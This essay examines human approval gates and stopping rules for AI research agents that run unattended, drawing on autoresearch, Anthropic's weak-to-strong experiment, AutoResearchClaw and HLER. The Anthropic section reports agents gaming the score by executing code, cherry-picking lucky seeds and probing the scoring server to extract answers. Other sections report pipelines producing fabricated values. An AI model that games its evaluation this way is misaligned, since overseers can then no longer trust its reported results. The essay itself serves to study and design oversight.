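# Human approval and stopping rules for AI research that runs unattended

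## How an unattended research run works

A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out research using tools such as a code editor, a job scheduler and a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). Companies and individual programmers now leave these agents to work for hours or days with nobody present. The agent chooses an experiment, writes the code, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next experiment. A run is one continuous period of this work, from launch to stop.

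Running research unattended saves a great deal of human time, but nobody is there to notice that an experiment is wasting money or that a result is implausibly good. Two mechanisms can substitute for this oversight. An approval gate is a point at which the run cannot continue until a named person or reviewer approves. A stopping rule is a condition, set before the run, under which the run must end or pause. One of the best-known systems of 2026 has no approval gate after launch and no stopping rule for the run as a whole, and it is small enough to describe almost completely.

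### Autoresearch: one experiment every five minutes

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, published autoresearch, a small program with which an agent improves the training of a language model overnight. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) describes the roles of its three main files. The first, prepare.py, downloads the data, trains the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads) and contains the evaluation. It stays fixed so that the same test applies to every experiment. The second, train.py, contains the model and its training procedure, and is the only file the agent may edit. The online publication Garry's List puts its length at about 630 lines. The third, program.md, contains the instructions in ordinary English. This file is all that the person contributes, though Karpathy has said that an AI wrote 90%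 of it.

According to the reading notes titled *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent first checks the state of the code in git, a program that stores successive versions of files. It then edits train.py to try an idea, such as a new architecture or a different learning rate, and starts training. Training ends after five minutes, and the code computes a single number, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. If the number has fallen, the agent saves the new version and builds on it. Otherwise, it resets train.py to the previous version. After a crash, it attempts a few repairs and then drops the idea.

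According to Verdent, a company that makes coding agents, Karpathy also wrote in the instructions that a tiny gain is not worth keeping if it makes the code uglier, and that a change that deletes code without losing performance is always worth keeping.

The five minutes apply to every experiment, whatever the agent has changed. A larger model that learns more from each example but runs slowly is therefore compared with a smaller, faster one after the same five minutes. The limit also sets the pace. In *AutoResearch Explorer*, Karpathy puts it at about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 a night. In one example run, the agent did 83 experiments and kept 15. Most such changes are modest, such as raising one learning rate from 0.6 to 0.8.

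The other 68 experiments are harder to see the next morning. Each reset removes the failed edit from the sequence of saved versions, so someone who looked only at that sequence would see 15 successes in a row. To learn how many attempts the agent made, they would need a log, a chronological record of the agent's actions and their results.

### A limit on each experiment and none on the run

In program.md, Karpathy tells the agent, in capitals, never to stop. Once the loop has begun, the agent is not to ask the person for permission to go on, and it continues until a person interrupts it. Karpathy's instructions fix how long each loop should run, but not when the agent should stop looping and report its results. Fortune (2026), relaying an article by the analyst Janakiram MSV in The New Stack, wrongly reported that the instructions included "a stopping criteria" that fixed both.

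The five-minute limit stops each experiment's training but not the run, though it is easy to mistake for a rule that does both. When the five minutes are up, the agent keeps or discards the change and starts another experiment, so the run can last a month. A stopping rule for the run would have to set either a clock time, such as seven in the morning, or a limit on something that accumulates across experiments, such as a maximum of 100 experiments. Autoresearch relies on a person to stop the run manually, and that person is asleep for most of the night.

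The instruction never to stop is sensible because an agent that pauses at midnight to ask whether it should continue, and gets its answer at 7 a.m., loses about 84 experiments. Never stopping also costs little on one graphics processor, just some electricity and the language model fees. The same instruction could become expensive if the agent can rent more machines.

### Longer and larger runs

Autoresearch automates one part of research, after a person has picked the question, the data and the measure of success. In a longer pipeline, agents start from a question, search the literature, form a hypothesis, design experiments, write and run the code, analyse the output and draft a paper. No single number is enough to decide whether to keep or revert work in this kind of pipeline. A bits-per-byte score doesn't measure whether the hypothesis was worth testing or whether the draft overstates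 the result, and a bad choice early on spoils everything built on it. OpenAI made a similar point in a September 2026 report on its own research, saying that a failure at any stage between an idea and a finished model can hold up the whole loop.

Anthropic's experiment of April 2026 lies between the two. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that worked in parallel on an open problem, weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising systems cleverer than themselves. Unlike most questions in AI safety it has a score, the "performance gap recovered":

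PGR = (result of the method − result of the weak teacher) ÷ (result with correct labels − result of the weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, the strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, and a new method brings the strong model to 75%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75.

A language model by itself only produces text. These nine could work as researchers because of the harness, the ordinary software around a model that passes it information, executes its actions and can halt it. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files, networks and machines it can reach. The agents shared a forum for findings and a store for code. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, adds that the team removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes. The agents had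 to send their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. Each agent received a vague starting direction, then chose its own hypotheses and experiments.

Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. This is a striking result on the original problem, but the gains shrank as Anthropic moved away from it. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, using datasets the agents had not used to develop it. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on coding worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

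The agents also gamed the score. On a coding task, where the strong model was supposed to learn to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Some trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best by luck, and built the next generation on it. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was about ten across hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. The evaluation ran on a separate machine, which protected it better than telling the agents to leave a file alone, but this did not prevent the gaming. The team caught these entries and disqualified them.

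During development, agents given a fixed sequence of steps (propose, plan, code, test, analyse) did worse than agents given no prescribed sequence, because the fixed sequence pushed them into full experiments before they had run a quick check of the premise. Wen and colleagues did not validate this finding at full scale, and it concerns prescribed workflows rather than human approval. Separate experiments have tested whether human input during a run improves the results. In a later project, Anthropic extended this autonomous approach by having Claude train models, without supervision, to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy.

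### Three activities that people call oversight

Anthropic concluded from all this that human oversight remains essential. The word covers at least three activities, and they protect against different things.

An approval gate requires a person to approve a step before it runs. It is the only one of the three that can prevent a step, but the run has to wait for the decision. A gate before every autoresearch experiment would require a decision every five minutes, or 96 in an eight-hour night, and nobody would read the last fifty carefully. Gates therefore make sense only at a few chosen steps. A run with no gates between launch and final output is fully autonomous, as autoresearch is once its loop begins.

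Watching and interrupting a run requires someone at a screen who can halt it, and usually nobody is there overnight. Wen and colleagues had a dashboard for following experiments. This kind of oversight also depends on how quickly the watcher can react. A person can stop a training job that has been going wrong for an hour, but a dataset can be deleted before anyone can intervene.

Reviewing afterwards means reading the log, the code and the results of the finished run. It cannot recover the money spent, but it can keep a false result from being accepted, as Anthropic's disqualifications did. The review depends heavily on who wrote the log. Wen and colleagues kept their log outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete it by accident, but an entry written by an agent may still be inaccurate. An independent record, a log of the agent's actions written by a system the agent does not control,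 is stronger evidence.

### How much agents now finish alone

The need for human approval and stopping rules depends on how often agents get things right without help. The best figures from real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

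Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more categories from the same data, including 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lower rate for launching than for monitoring is a concern for overnight runs because launching is the step that commits the money.

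Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in agents' success rate may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If people learn which jobs agents do well and hand over more of those, the success rate rises even if the models don't change. Work that looks complete can also contain errors that take a person considerable effort to fix. Even so, in October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times the figure for May, and at peak times two thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once. A researcher running that many agents is unlikely to follow them all closely.

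METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a large suite of test tasks to measure a related quantity, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long an expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off with length. At t = h, the chance is one half.

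Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of around 110 minutes for the best models of their time, such as OpenAI's o3. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. It reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. On OpenAI's own work, the halfway mark is near the low end of a two-to-four-hour range.

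The writer Ramez Naam takes company figures like OpenAI's as proof that the benchmark charts mislead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tasks a machine can grade are tidier than real work, and that projections from METR's chart therefore overstate how much real work AI can finish. METR's newer tests lend this some support. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The measured horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

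Both sets of figures measure a task's length by the time a person would need for it, so neither shows how many hours an agent can safely run. An autoresearch agent works through the night without ever doing a long task, because a fixed test checks each small change and a reset undoes the bad ones. Without the test, errors accumulate. If an overnight job required an agent both to launch a training run and to monitor it, and OpenAI's success rates for the two tasks were independent, the job would succeed about 28% of the time.

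## What experiments show about adding human approval

If an agent completes both halves of a two-step overnight job only 28% of the time, having a person check its work between the steps should probably improve that rate. It is less clear by how much, or how many such checks are worth waiting for. In 2026 several groups tried to measure this by giving the same agents similar work with more or less human input. Most of the samples are small, and two of the experiments used a script in place of a person.

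### Seven degrees of intervention

AutoResearchClaw, a separate system from Karpathy's autoresearch, turns a research topic into a finished paper in 23 stages, from the literature search through experiment design, coding and analysis to the final draft. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes, ranging from full autonomy to human approval at every stage. Each finished paper received a score from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance.

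Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which leaves out the 13 runs that never produced one. Eleven of those runs ended at the drafting stage, where the pipeline does not write a paper if the experiments have produced no usable numbers. Someone who launches ten runs cares how many acceptable papers result, so the last column of the table gives that count.

| Mode | Where the input comes | Interventions | Valid papers, of 10 | Mean score | Accepted, share of valid | Accepted, of 10 topics |
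|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| CoPilot | The Gate-Only points plus hypotheses, result analysis and paper draft | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
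| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, paper draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

More human intervention did not steadily produce better papers. Intervention at six chosen points led to seven accepted papers, the most of any setup. Three gates led to five, as did approval at all 23 stages, while eight pauses at phase boundaries led to three.

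Those six points are the early three plus the late three, so the last two rows of the table show the effect of each half alone. Early input makes the experiment feasible. On one topic, it cut the design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified the right statistical tests. But with early input alone, nobody checked whether the finished paper claimed more than its results supported, and only three papers passed. Late input corrects the claims, and it led to some of the best individual papers, but it cannot supply evidence that the experiments didn't produce. Four of the ten late-only runs produced no valid paper. Gate-Only used the same number of interventions as either half, spread them across the early and late stages, and got five papers accepted.

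One topic shows how an unattended run can fail without crashing. The question was which form of cross-validation works best for choosing a model when data are scarce. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest, and its forms differ in how they split the data. The fully autonomous run compared eight forms and found zero bias and zero variance for all of them, so the results could not show which was better. The pipeline's checker flagged the identical conditions, but the run continued and wrote the paper. A later check, which compares the numbers in a paper with the experiment logs, passed it because the zeros were in the logs. The paper scored 4.0.

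In the CoPilot run on the same topic, the guidance was to confirm that the different forms gave different results, check that the slowest fitted the time budget, and claim nothing that was not in the logs. The resulting paper compared nine procedures, found real differences and scored 8.0. Liu and colleagues take the case as evidence for well-placed human input. It is equally good evidence for a stopping rule, since software had already detected the problem but was not authorized to halt the run.

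### How far the comparison can be trusted

No person took part in any of these runs. Liu and colleagues disclose in their appendices that they scripted the expert interventions in advance and fed them in at the scheduled stages. The experiment therefore measures how much good advice helps at different points, assuming that somebody gives it. It doesn't test whether a human reviewer would still be concentrating at the nineteenth approval. And if Liu and colleagues already knew how the autonomous runs had failed when they wrote the script, their advice was better than a reviewer could have given at the time.

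Liu and colleagues also do not say who or what scored the papers in this comparison. They label the two scores in the cross-validation case as coming from stage 20, the pipeline's own final quality check and also one of the points where CoPilot receives input. If stage 20 scored every paper, the advice could have raised the scores directly as well as improving the papers. The scorer also missed fabrication. In a separate test without the check on reported numbers, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five, and three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

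Even the number of interventions is uncertain. The main text gives 19 for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step, but the table gives 6 and 23. CoPilot can also pause when the system's confidence is low, which may explain part of the difference, but Liu and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. CoPilot, the best mode, could therefore need about three times as many interventions as the table shows.

The sample is also small, at ten topics with one run each. If full autonomy and CoPilot were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 2 of 10 against 7 of 10 in about 7% of such experiments, by Fisher's exact test. For Step-by-Step against CoPilot, at 5 and 7 of 10, it would do so in 65%. The mean scores separate those two modes more clearly, but they appear to cover only valid papers. Counting each missing paper as zero shrinks CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step from 2.1 points to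 0.6. The results moderately support some human input over none, but give very little support for human input at six points in the process rather than 23.

Liu and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, on 25 topics, with a clearer scoring method. Two AI reviewers used a detailed rubric to grade the code, its execution and the analysis of the results. CoPilot scored 0.648 and full autonomy 0.596. Two rival autonomous systems using the same model scored 0.511 and 0.419, so pipeline design mattered more than human input. About four fifths of CoPilot's gain over full autonomy came from better analysis of results, and very little came from better code.

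Extra computing did not make up for the lack of advice either. When Liu and colleagues ran the fully autonomous pipeline three times on each topic and kept the best paper, three of the ten selected papers passed.

### Approvals that carry no information

Approval at every stage scored lower than approval at six stages. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the extra interventions, most of which were bare approvals that interrupted the work and gave the system no information.

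An experiment in *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating how much stopping to ask a user harms an agent's work. The agent, running on the small model GPT-5-mini, did ten research tasks that each went from an idea to a written report. It scored 0.39 when it had no way to ask questions. When it had a tool for asking and was encouraged to use it, it asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When it was told to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24. Every reply was an automatic message to continue, so the agent was interrupted without getting any guidance. The result is preliminary because it comes from ten tasks and one small model, but the setup resembles a tired reviewer approving every request.

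The first two conditions of that experiment suggest a different problem, which is that an agent allowed to ask for help whenever it needs to rarely asks. Emami and colleagues found that it tended to make an assumption instead, even when a resource it needed was missing. Approval gates at fixed points do not depend on the agent recognising that it is in trouble.

Human input may matter most when a run has stalled. *PaperClaw* (2026), which describes another paper-writing pipeline, compares one fully autonomous paper with one that a person steered throughout. Its table gives them overall scores of 6.5 and 7.0, although the text reports a tie at 7.0. The papers were on different topics, and a language model judged them. A third draft, from an autonomous run that had stopped after a feasibility check, scored 3.0. The paper concludes that steering rescues weak runs more than it improves good ones.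 This evidence is close to anecdotal, but it fits the Gate-Only row above, where three interventions were enough for all ten runs to yield a valid paper.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that at a conference for papers written largely by AI, accepted papers had involved more human guidance than rejected ones. This is consistent with the experiments, but it doesn't establish that the guidance helped, because people may simply have put more time into projects that were already going well.

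### Human gates compared with fixed code

Teams that add approval gates often tighten their software at the same time, so either change could explain a better result. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. Their system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), takes a social science dataset, chooses a question, estimates an effect and writes a paper.

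The full version of HLER has three human gates, where a person chooses the research question, reviews the identification strategy (the argument for reading a correlation as cause and effect) and decides whether to publish. The first two come before the person can see the final estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the reasoning and writing, but fixed code prepares the data and calculates the results. In the unconstrained version, the same model also writes the code for those steps, and the run moves from stage to stage without approval.

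The main experiment had 200 runs, with 25 unconstrained runs and 25 full HLER runs on each of four datasets. Three social scientists judged every output without being told which version had produced it. They found a critical failure in 72% of unconstrained runs and 16% of full HLER runs. Fabrications such as invented references were the main fault in 21 unconstrained runs and 3 full HLER runs.

The gap was widest on a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. On a modern survey of Chinese retirees, they fell from 64% to 20%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that structure helps most with data that is rare in the model's training set. A search of the medical literature found 2 papers that mentioned the Qing dataset and 5,175 that mentioned the retirement survey. With only 25 runs in each group, their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

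**What happens to the comparison when a refusal counts as a success**

If the person at the last gate refused to publish because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success. One such run examined whether rural health insurance in China had reduced inflammation, by comparing rural people with city dwellers. The method works only if inflammation was following similar trends in the two groups before the insurance was introduced, and a test showed clearly that it was not. The model played this down in its early drafts. Later rounds of automated review treated it as a serious defect, and the person at the gate declined to publish.

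That was the right decision, and preventing a false claim is valuable. But the unconstrained version had no way to reject anything, and a gate that rejected every paper would have had a failure rate of zero. The figures of 72% and 16% therefore measure how often bad papers got out, not how often each version did good research.

In the full HLER version, 35% of runs failed on identification, but only 16% were counted as failing overall. At least 19 of the 100 runs therefore had a weak causal argument but weren't counted as failures, probably because of how refusals were treated. If every run that missed at least one of the three criteria (feasibility, identification and consistency) had counted, the failure rate would have been between 35% and 74%, depending on how much the faults overlapped. In the unconstrained version they overlapped almost completely, with 71% of runs failing on consistency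 and 72% failing overall. A similar overlap in the full version would put its rate near the bottom of the range. If so, the whole package roughly halved the rate of flawed work, and the gates stopped many of the remaining flawed papers from getting out.

Zhu and colleagues do not say how many runs ended in refusal, so nobody can calculate the number of sound, publishable papers per hundred runs. Any judge who saw a documented refusal would also have known which version they were looking at.

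**Which of the two changes did more**

The remaining 80 runs tested gates and fixed code separately, with 20 runs for each combination.

| | No human gates | Human gates |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the data and estimation code | 70% failed (14 runs) | 45% failed (9 runs) |
| Fixed code | 35% failed (7 runs) | 20% failed (4 runs) |

Fixed code alone cut failures by half, approval gates alone cut them by about a third, and using both gave the lowest failure rate. The difference between fixed code alone and gates alone was two runs out of 20, which could easily be chance. But if refusals counted as successes here too, the scoring favoured the gates, and fixed code still had fewer failures.

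It is not clear how the fixed code helped. It would most obviously reduce mistakes in handling data, but in the main experiment the judges named such a mistake as the main fault in only one run of each version. They recorded only one main fault per run, so more visible faults, such as a conclusion that did not match the estimates, may have masked data errors.

An earlier experiment on the same system also shows software doing work that could be mistaken for a reviewer's. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) gave the model a list of a dataset's variables before asking it for research questions. Of the questions it proposed, 87% were feasible, compared with 41% when it knew only the dataset's name and general subject. Both figures were measured before any person chose among the questions. Checking that a variable exists takes a few lines of code and can run unattended.

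### Research that has a score

Karpathy argues for less human involvement in research that has an objective metric, though he expects agents to do worse in "softer" areas. He had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, and in one night an agent found improvements he had missed, including settings that affect one another. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he concludes that people who want to get the most from these tools must stop prompting each step themselves. He also thinks that researchers at the large laboratories trust their own intuition too much. Fortune quotes him making a broader claim, that agents can optimize any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

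In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, unattended agents far outscored two human researchers, but one form of human input did help. Wen and colleagues compared a team of nine agents, each given a different starting direction, with a team of nine given none. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers. People chose the directions before launch, so no agent had to wait for a decision.

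Anthropic later applied automated research to ten measurable alignment failures and closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The agent outscored 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method but, unlike the agent, could not test and revise their ideas. Both projects compare agents with people, whereas Karpathy's advice concerns agents with and without a person's help.

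Agents can still do the practical work alone when there is no score. In the two case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers, while people only fixed the tooling, supplied passwords and extended a deadline. Expert reviewers objected that one paper relied on a possibly circular measure and that the other had too little validation. These are faults of judgement, in the "softer" part of research where Karpathy expects agents to be weaker.

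### Five minutes of steering

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a test of Karpathy's program with and without a person's help. Prolific is a company that recruits people for studies, including evaluations of AI. It asked the agent, Claude Opus 4.7, to improve the training of a small chat model on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had judged one better. The metric was the share of unseen pairs on which the trained model agreed with GPT-4's choice. An untrained model scores 0.500 by construction.

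The agent had 50 slots of about ten minutes each. Five failed because of harness errors, and experiments ran in the other 45. After eight hours, the final recipe scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. Experiment 18 had reached 0.508, but when the agent tried to recover that result, it got 0.454. The loop keeps or discards each change based on one measurement, so it can keep a change that scored well by luck and build later experiments on it.

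A researcher then opened a new session with the same model, showed it the record of the run, and asked it to assess the progress so far and propose something untried. The model suggested using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and keeping only the pairs in which one answer was clearly better. That scored 0.628. Without further prompting, the model proposed doubling the size of the added weights, which raised the score to 0.648. The researcher had spent about five minutes on this. The agent had listed LoRA as a promising direction around experiment 10 but never tried it in the remaining 40.

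Prolific checked the metric with 1,507 blind comparisons by 305 people. The metric separated good recipes from bad ones but did not identify the best one. People preferred the two new recipes to the untrained model 66% and 60% of the time, and the overnight recipes about 52% of the time, which is within chance. The recipe that scored 0.648 on the metric ranked below the one that scored 0.628 and came second overall, although the two were nearly tied when people compared them directly.

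This result counts against the broad version of Karpathy's claim, because the task had a metric that was easy to evaluate and used his own program, yet eight hours of optimisation made no progress. But it was one run on one small model, by Prolific, a company that sells human evaluation and benefits if human input matters. The second stage also changed more than the presence of a person. The model saw the whole history in a fresh conversation and was explicitly asked to look for something different. That request needed no expertise, and Prolific recommends scripting it as a regular check-in. There was no control run in which software sent the same sentence every ten experiments. If such a run also reached 0.648, it would show that improving the loop was enough without adding a person.

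### Whether a script could do the steering

Other evidence suggests that a scripted request would work less well when the agent has to admit that its current plan is wrong. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 248 times that senior researchers had corrected research agents' plans, from six months of work on 26 projects. They showed models the project record up to each correction, along with the original and corrected plans, and asked which plan was better. At medium reasoning effort, four of five leading models chose the corrected plan less than half the time. The best model score at any setting was 63.5%, while researchers new to the projects scored 73.4%.

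Asking the models to reconsider did not reliably help, and at medium effort every model did worse with the project record than without it. This may be because a model relying on the record will repeat its mistakes. In one case, a small model had scored zero on several groups of programming problems, and the agent planned to switch to a larger one. According to a note in the record, earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the scoring. But the scoring program had skipped the step that extracts an answer from the model's text, and the larger model would have hit the same fault. A prompt like Prolific's, which asks for a new idea, partly avoids this problem because it does not require the model to reject the old one.

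Sun and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping mainly cases on which the models' answers varied, so the scores do not describe research decisions in general. Every case also starts from a human correction that the project's later history helped to justify, so advice that sent an agent in the wrong direction was unlikely to be included.

Complete logs do contain advice of that kind. An appendix to *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for explaining what happens inside a model, lists all 22 human inputs to a research agent over 25.5 hours. Several were housekeeping, such as restarting the loop or insisting on proper logs, and three concerned the research direction. Nearly four hours in, when the agent's small adjustments were having little effect, the researchers told it to try radical approaches. It responded with an idea of its own that ended the plateau. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous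 Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people also noticed a plateau and told the agent to favour structural changes over tuning, without specifying which changes to make.

After ten and a half hours and 49 experiments, the *Pando* researchers tried much the same thing again, encouraging "ground-breaking ideas from first principle". The agent spent the next four and a half hours, more than a sixth of the run, on ideas that all made performance worse. The researchers also urged it to test a method it had already ranked low, and the result confirmed the agent's judgment. None of the nine breakthroughs in the log came from a person telling the agent what to try.

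## Which steps should wait for a person

The experiments on human input compared the quality of the finished work but did not account for the delay while waiting for a reply. That delay is short during the day but can be long enough overnight to make an approval gate impractical.

### Comparing a review with the wait

A step should wait for approval when the loss that a review prevents, on average, is larger than the cost of the review:

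p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the step is wrong, d is the probability that the reviewer notices the error if there is one, L is the loss if a wrong step goes ahead, and c is the combined loss from the review and the wait.

Suppose an agent wants to start a training job that will waste $400 if its settings are wrong (all figures here are invented). There is a 10% chance that they are wrong, and a reviewer would catch the mistake 60% of the time, so a review saves 0.1 × 0.6 × $400, or $24, on average. During the day, the reviewer replies within minutes and the interruption costs about $5, so the agent should wait. At 1 a.m., the reply is six hours away and a rented machine sits idle at $8 an hour. Waiting then costs $48, twice what the review saves, so the agent should go ahead.

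Now suppose the agent wants to delete a dataset that would cost $10,000 to rebuild. The deletion has only a 1% chance of being a mistake, but the same reviewer saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $60, on average. That exceeds $48, so the deletion waits until morning even though it is ten times less likely to be a mistake than the training job.

Dividing both sides of the inequality by p × d gives the most an agent should risk without asking. With a 10% chance of error and the same reviewer, that limit is about $83 by day and $800 at night. The higher limit at night gives the agent less extra freedom than it appears to, because L rises at night as well as c. A faulty job that someone would cancel after an hour in the afternoon can run until morning.

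These quantities are all hard to estimate. Past success rates give a rough idea of p. OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the tasks that involved launching a training run, but many failed launches presumably crash at once and waste very little. There is less evidence about d. Zhu and colleagues, whose HLER system had three human gates, did not record how long the reviewers spent at each gate or whether different reviewers would have agreed.

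The value of d also depends on how many other requests the reviewer receives. If fifty trivial requests a day lower d from 0.6 to 0.1, reviewing the $400 job saves only $4, less than a daytime interruption costs. A gate on a harmless step therefore delays the work and also makes review less effective at the gates that matter.

Machine time is often the smallest part of L. An HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs between $0.80 and $1.50 in model fees, so even a perfect reviewer could save at most $1.50 in fees by stopping a run that was certain to fail. The gates were worth having because a false finding could mislead everyone who relied on it. In Karpathy's autoresearch, a bad edit wastes five minutes on one processor and can be removed with a reset, so L is only a few cents and waiting for a person's approval isn't worthwhile.

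Reviewers also reject sound steps. If 90% of training jobs are sound, a reviewer rejects 5% of those, and each would have produced $100 of useful results, the mistaken rejections cost 0.9 × 0.05 × $100, or $4.50 per review. That nearly doubles the cost of the daytime gate, though the gate still saves more than it costs.

In a typical run, only a few kinds of step should wait for a person regardless of the hour. Deleting the only copy of something, publishing a result, and writing to people outside the team should wait because nobody can undo them. Changes to the evaluation should also wait, because every later result depends on the evaluation, and a person who reads only the scores the next morning would not see that their meaning had changed. Ordinary code edits can go ahead. Whether a large job should wait depends on the hour.

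### Parking the step

An agent that needs approval at 1 a.m. can park the step instead of idling or going ahead without approval. To park a step, the agent saves the request with everything the reviewer will need and does other permitted work until the reply comes.

Parking lowers c because the machine is no longer idle. Waiting costs only the difference in value between the work the agent wanted to do and the work it does instead. If the original work was worth $8 an hour and the substitute is worth $6, six hours of waiting cost $12, so the $24 review of the training job is worth having at night too.

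Parking a step until a person approves it works only if the agent's other work does not depend on the answer. An agent that parks its choice of dataset and then runs twenty experiments on the dataset it prefers has effectively approved its own request, because a refusal in the morning would waste the whole night's work. The harness therefore has to track which tasks the parked step affects, or the agent needs a separate list of approved tasks to work on instead. Circumstances can also change overnight, so a step that was sensible when requested at 1 a.m. may need another check before it runs at 7 a.m.

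Sometimes the agent can make a step safer instead of waiting for a person's approval. It can move the dataset to a folder it has no permission to empty and leave the deletion to a person. Storage costs a few dollars, and a mistake no longer costs $10,000. Before the $400 training job, it can run a $5 trial. A trial that exposes half of the faulty settings saves $20 on average, nearly as much as the human review, and can run at any hour.

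Liu and colleagues require the experiment code in AutoResearchClaw, their paper-writing pipeline with seven levels of human involvement, to begin with a pilot on two conditions and three to five random starting points. If every condition gets the same score, the program prints a warning and adjusts the difficulty before the full experiment.

### How much attention a gate deserves

The inequality applies to one step at a time, but a reviewer's attention is limited, and effort spent at a gate can't go toward overseeing the rest of the project. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for dividing the reviewer's attention.

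They split a project into blocks of work, such as choosing a question or interpreting an estimate. In each block an agent produces several candidate outputs and keeps the best. The researcher has one unit of effort for the block and gives a share λ of it to a gate. The remaining 1 − λ goes to general oversight of the whole workflow. The best share for the gate is

λ* = (1/ψA) × log(χ n ψA / ψZ)

where log is the natural logarithm.

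| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on the gate's share when it rises |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of candidate outputs | Raises it |
| χ | How tightly the candidates cluster in quality; a low value means that a few are far better than the rest | Raises it |
| ψA | How much a unit of effort achieves at the gate | Usually lowers it, because less effort is enough |
| ψZ | How much a unit of effort achieves in general oversight | Lowers it |

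The formula comes from an assumption about what determines the quality of a block. Zhu and colleagues multiply the quality of the agent's best candidate by two factors. General oversight improves the work by a factor of exp(ψZ(1 − λ)). Coordinating the candidates damages it by a factor of exp(−χ n e^(−ψA λ)), and attention at the gate reduces that damage. The best split is the one at which a little more effort would achieve equal amounts in either place:

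χ n ψA e^(−ψA λ) = ψZ

Solving this for λ gives the formula.

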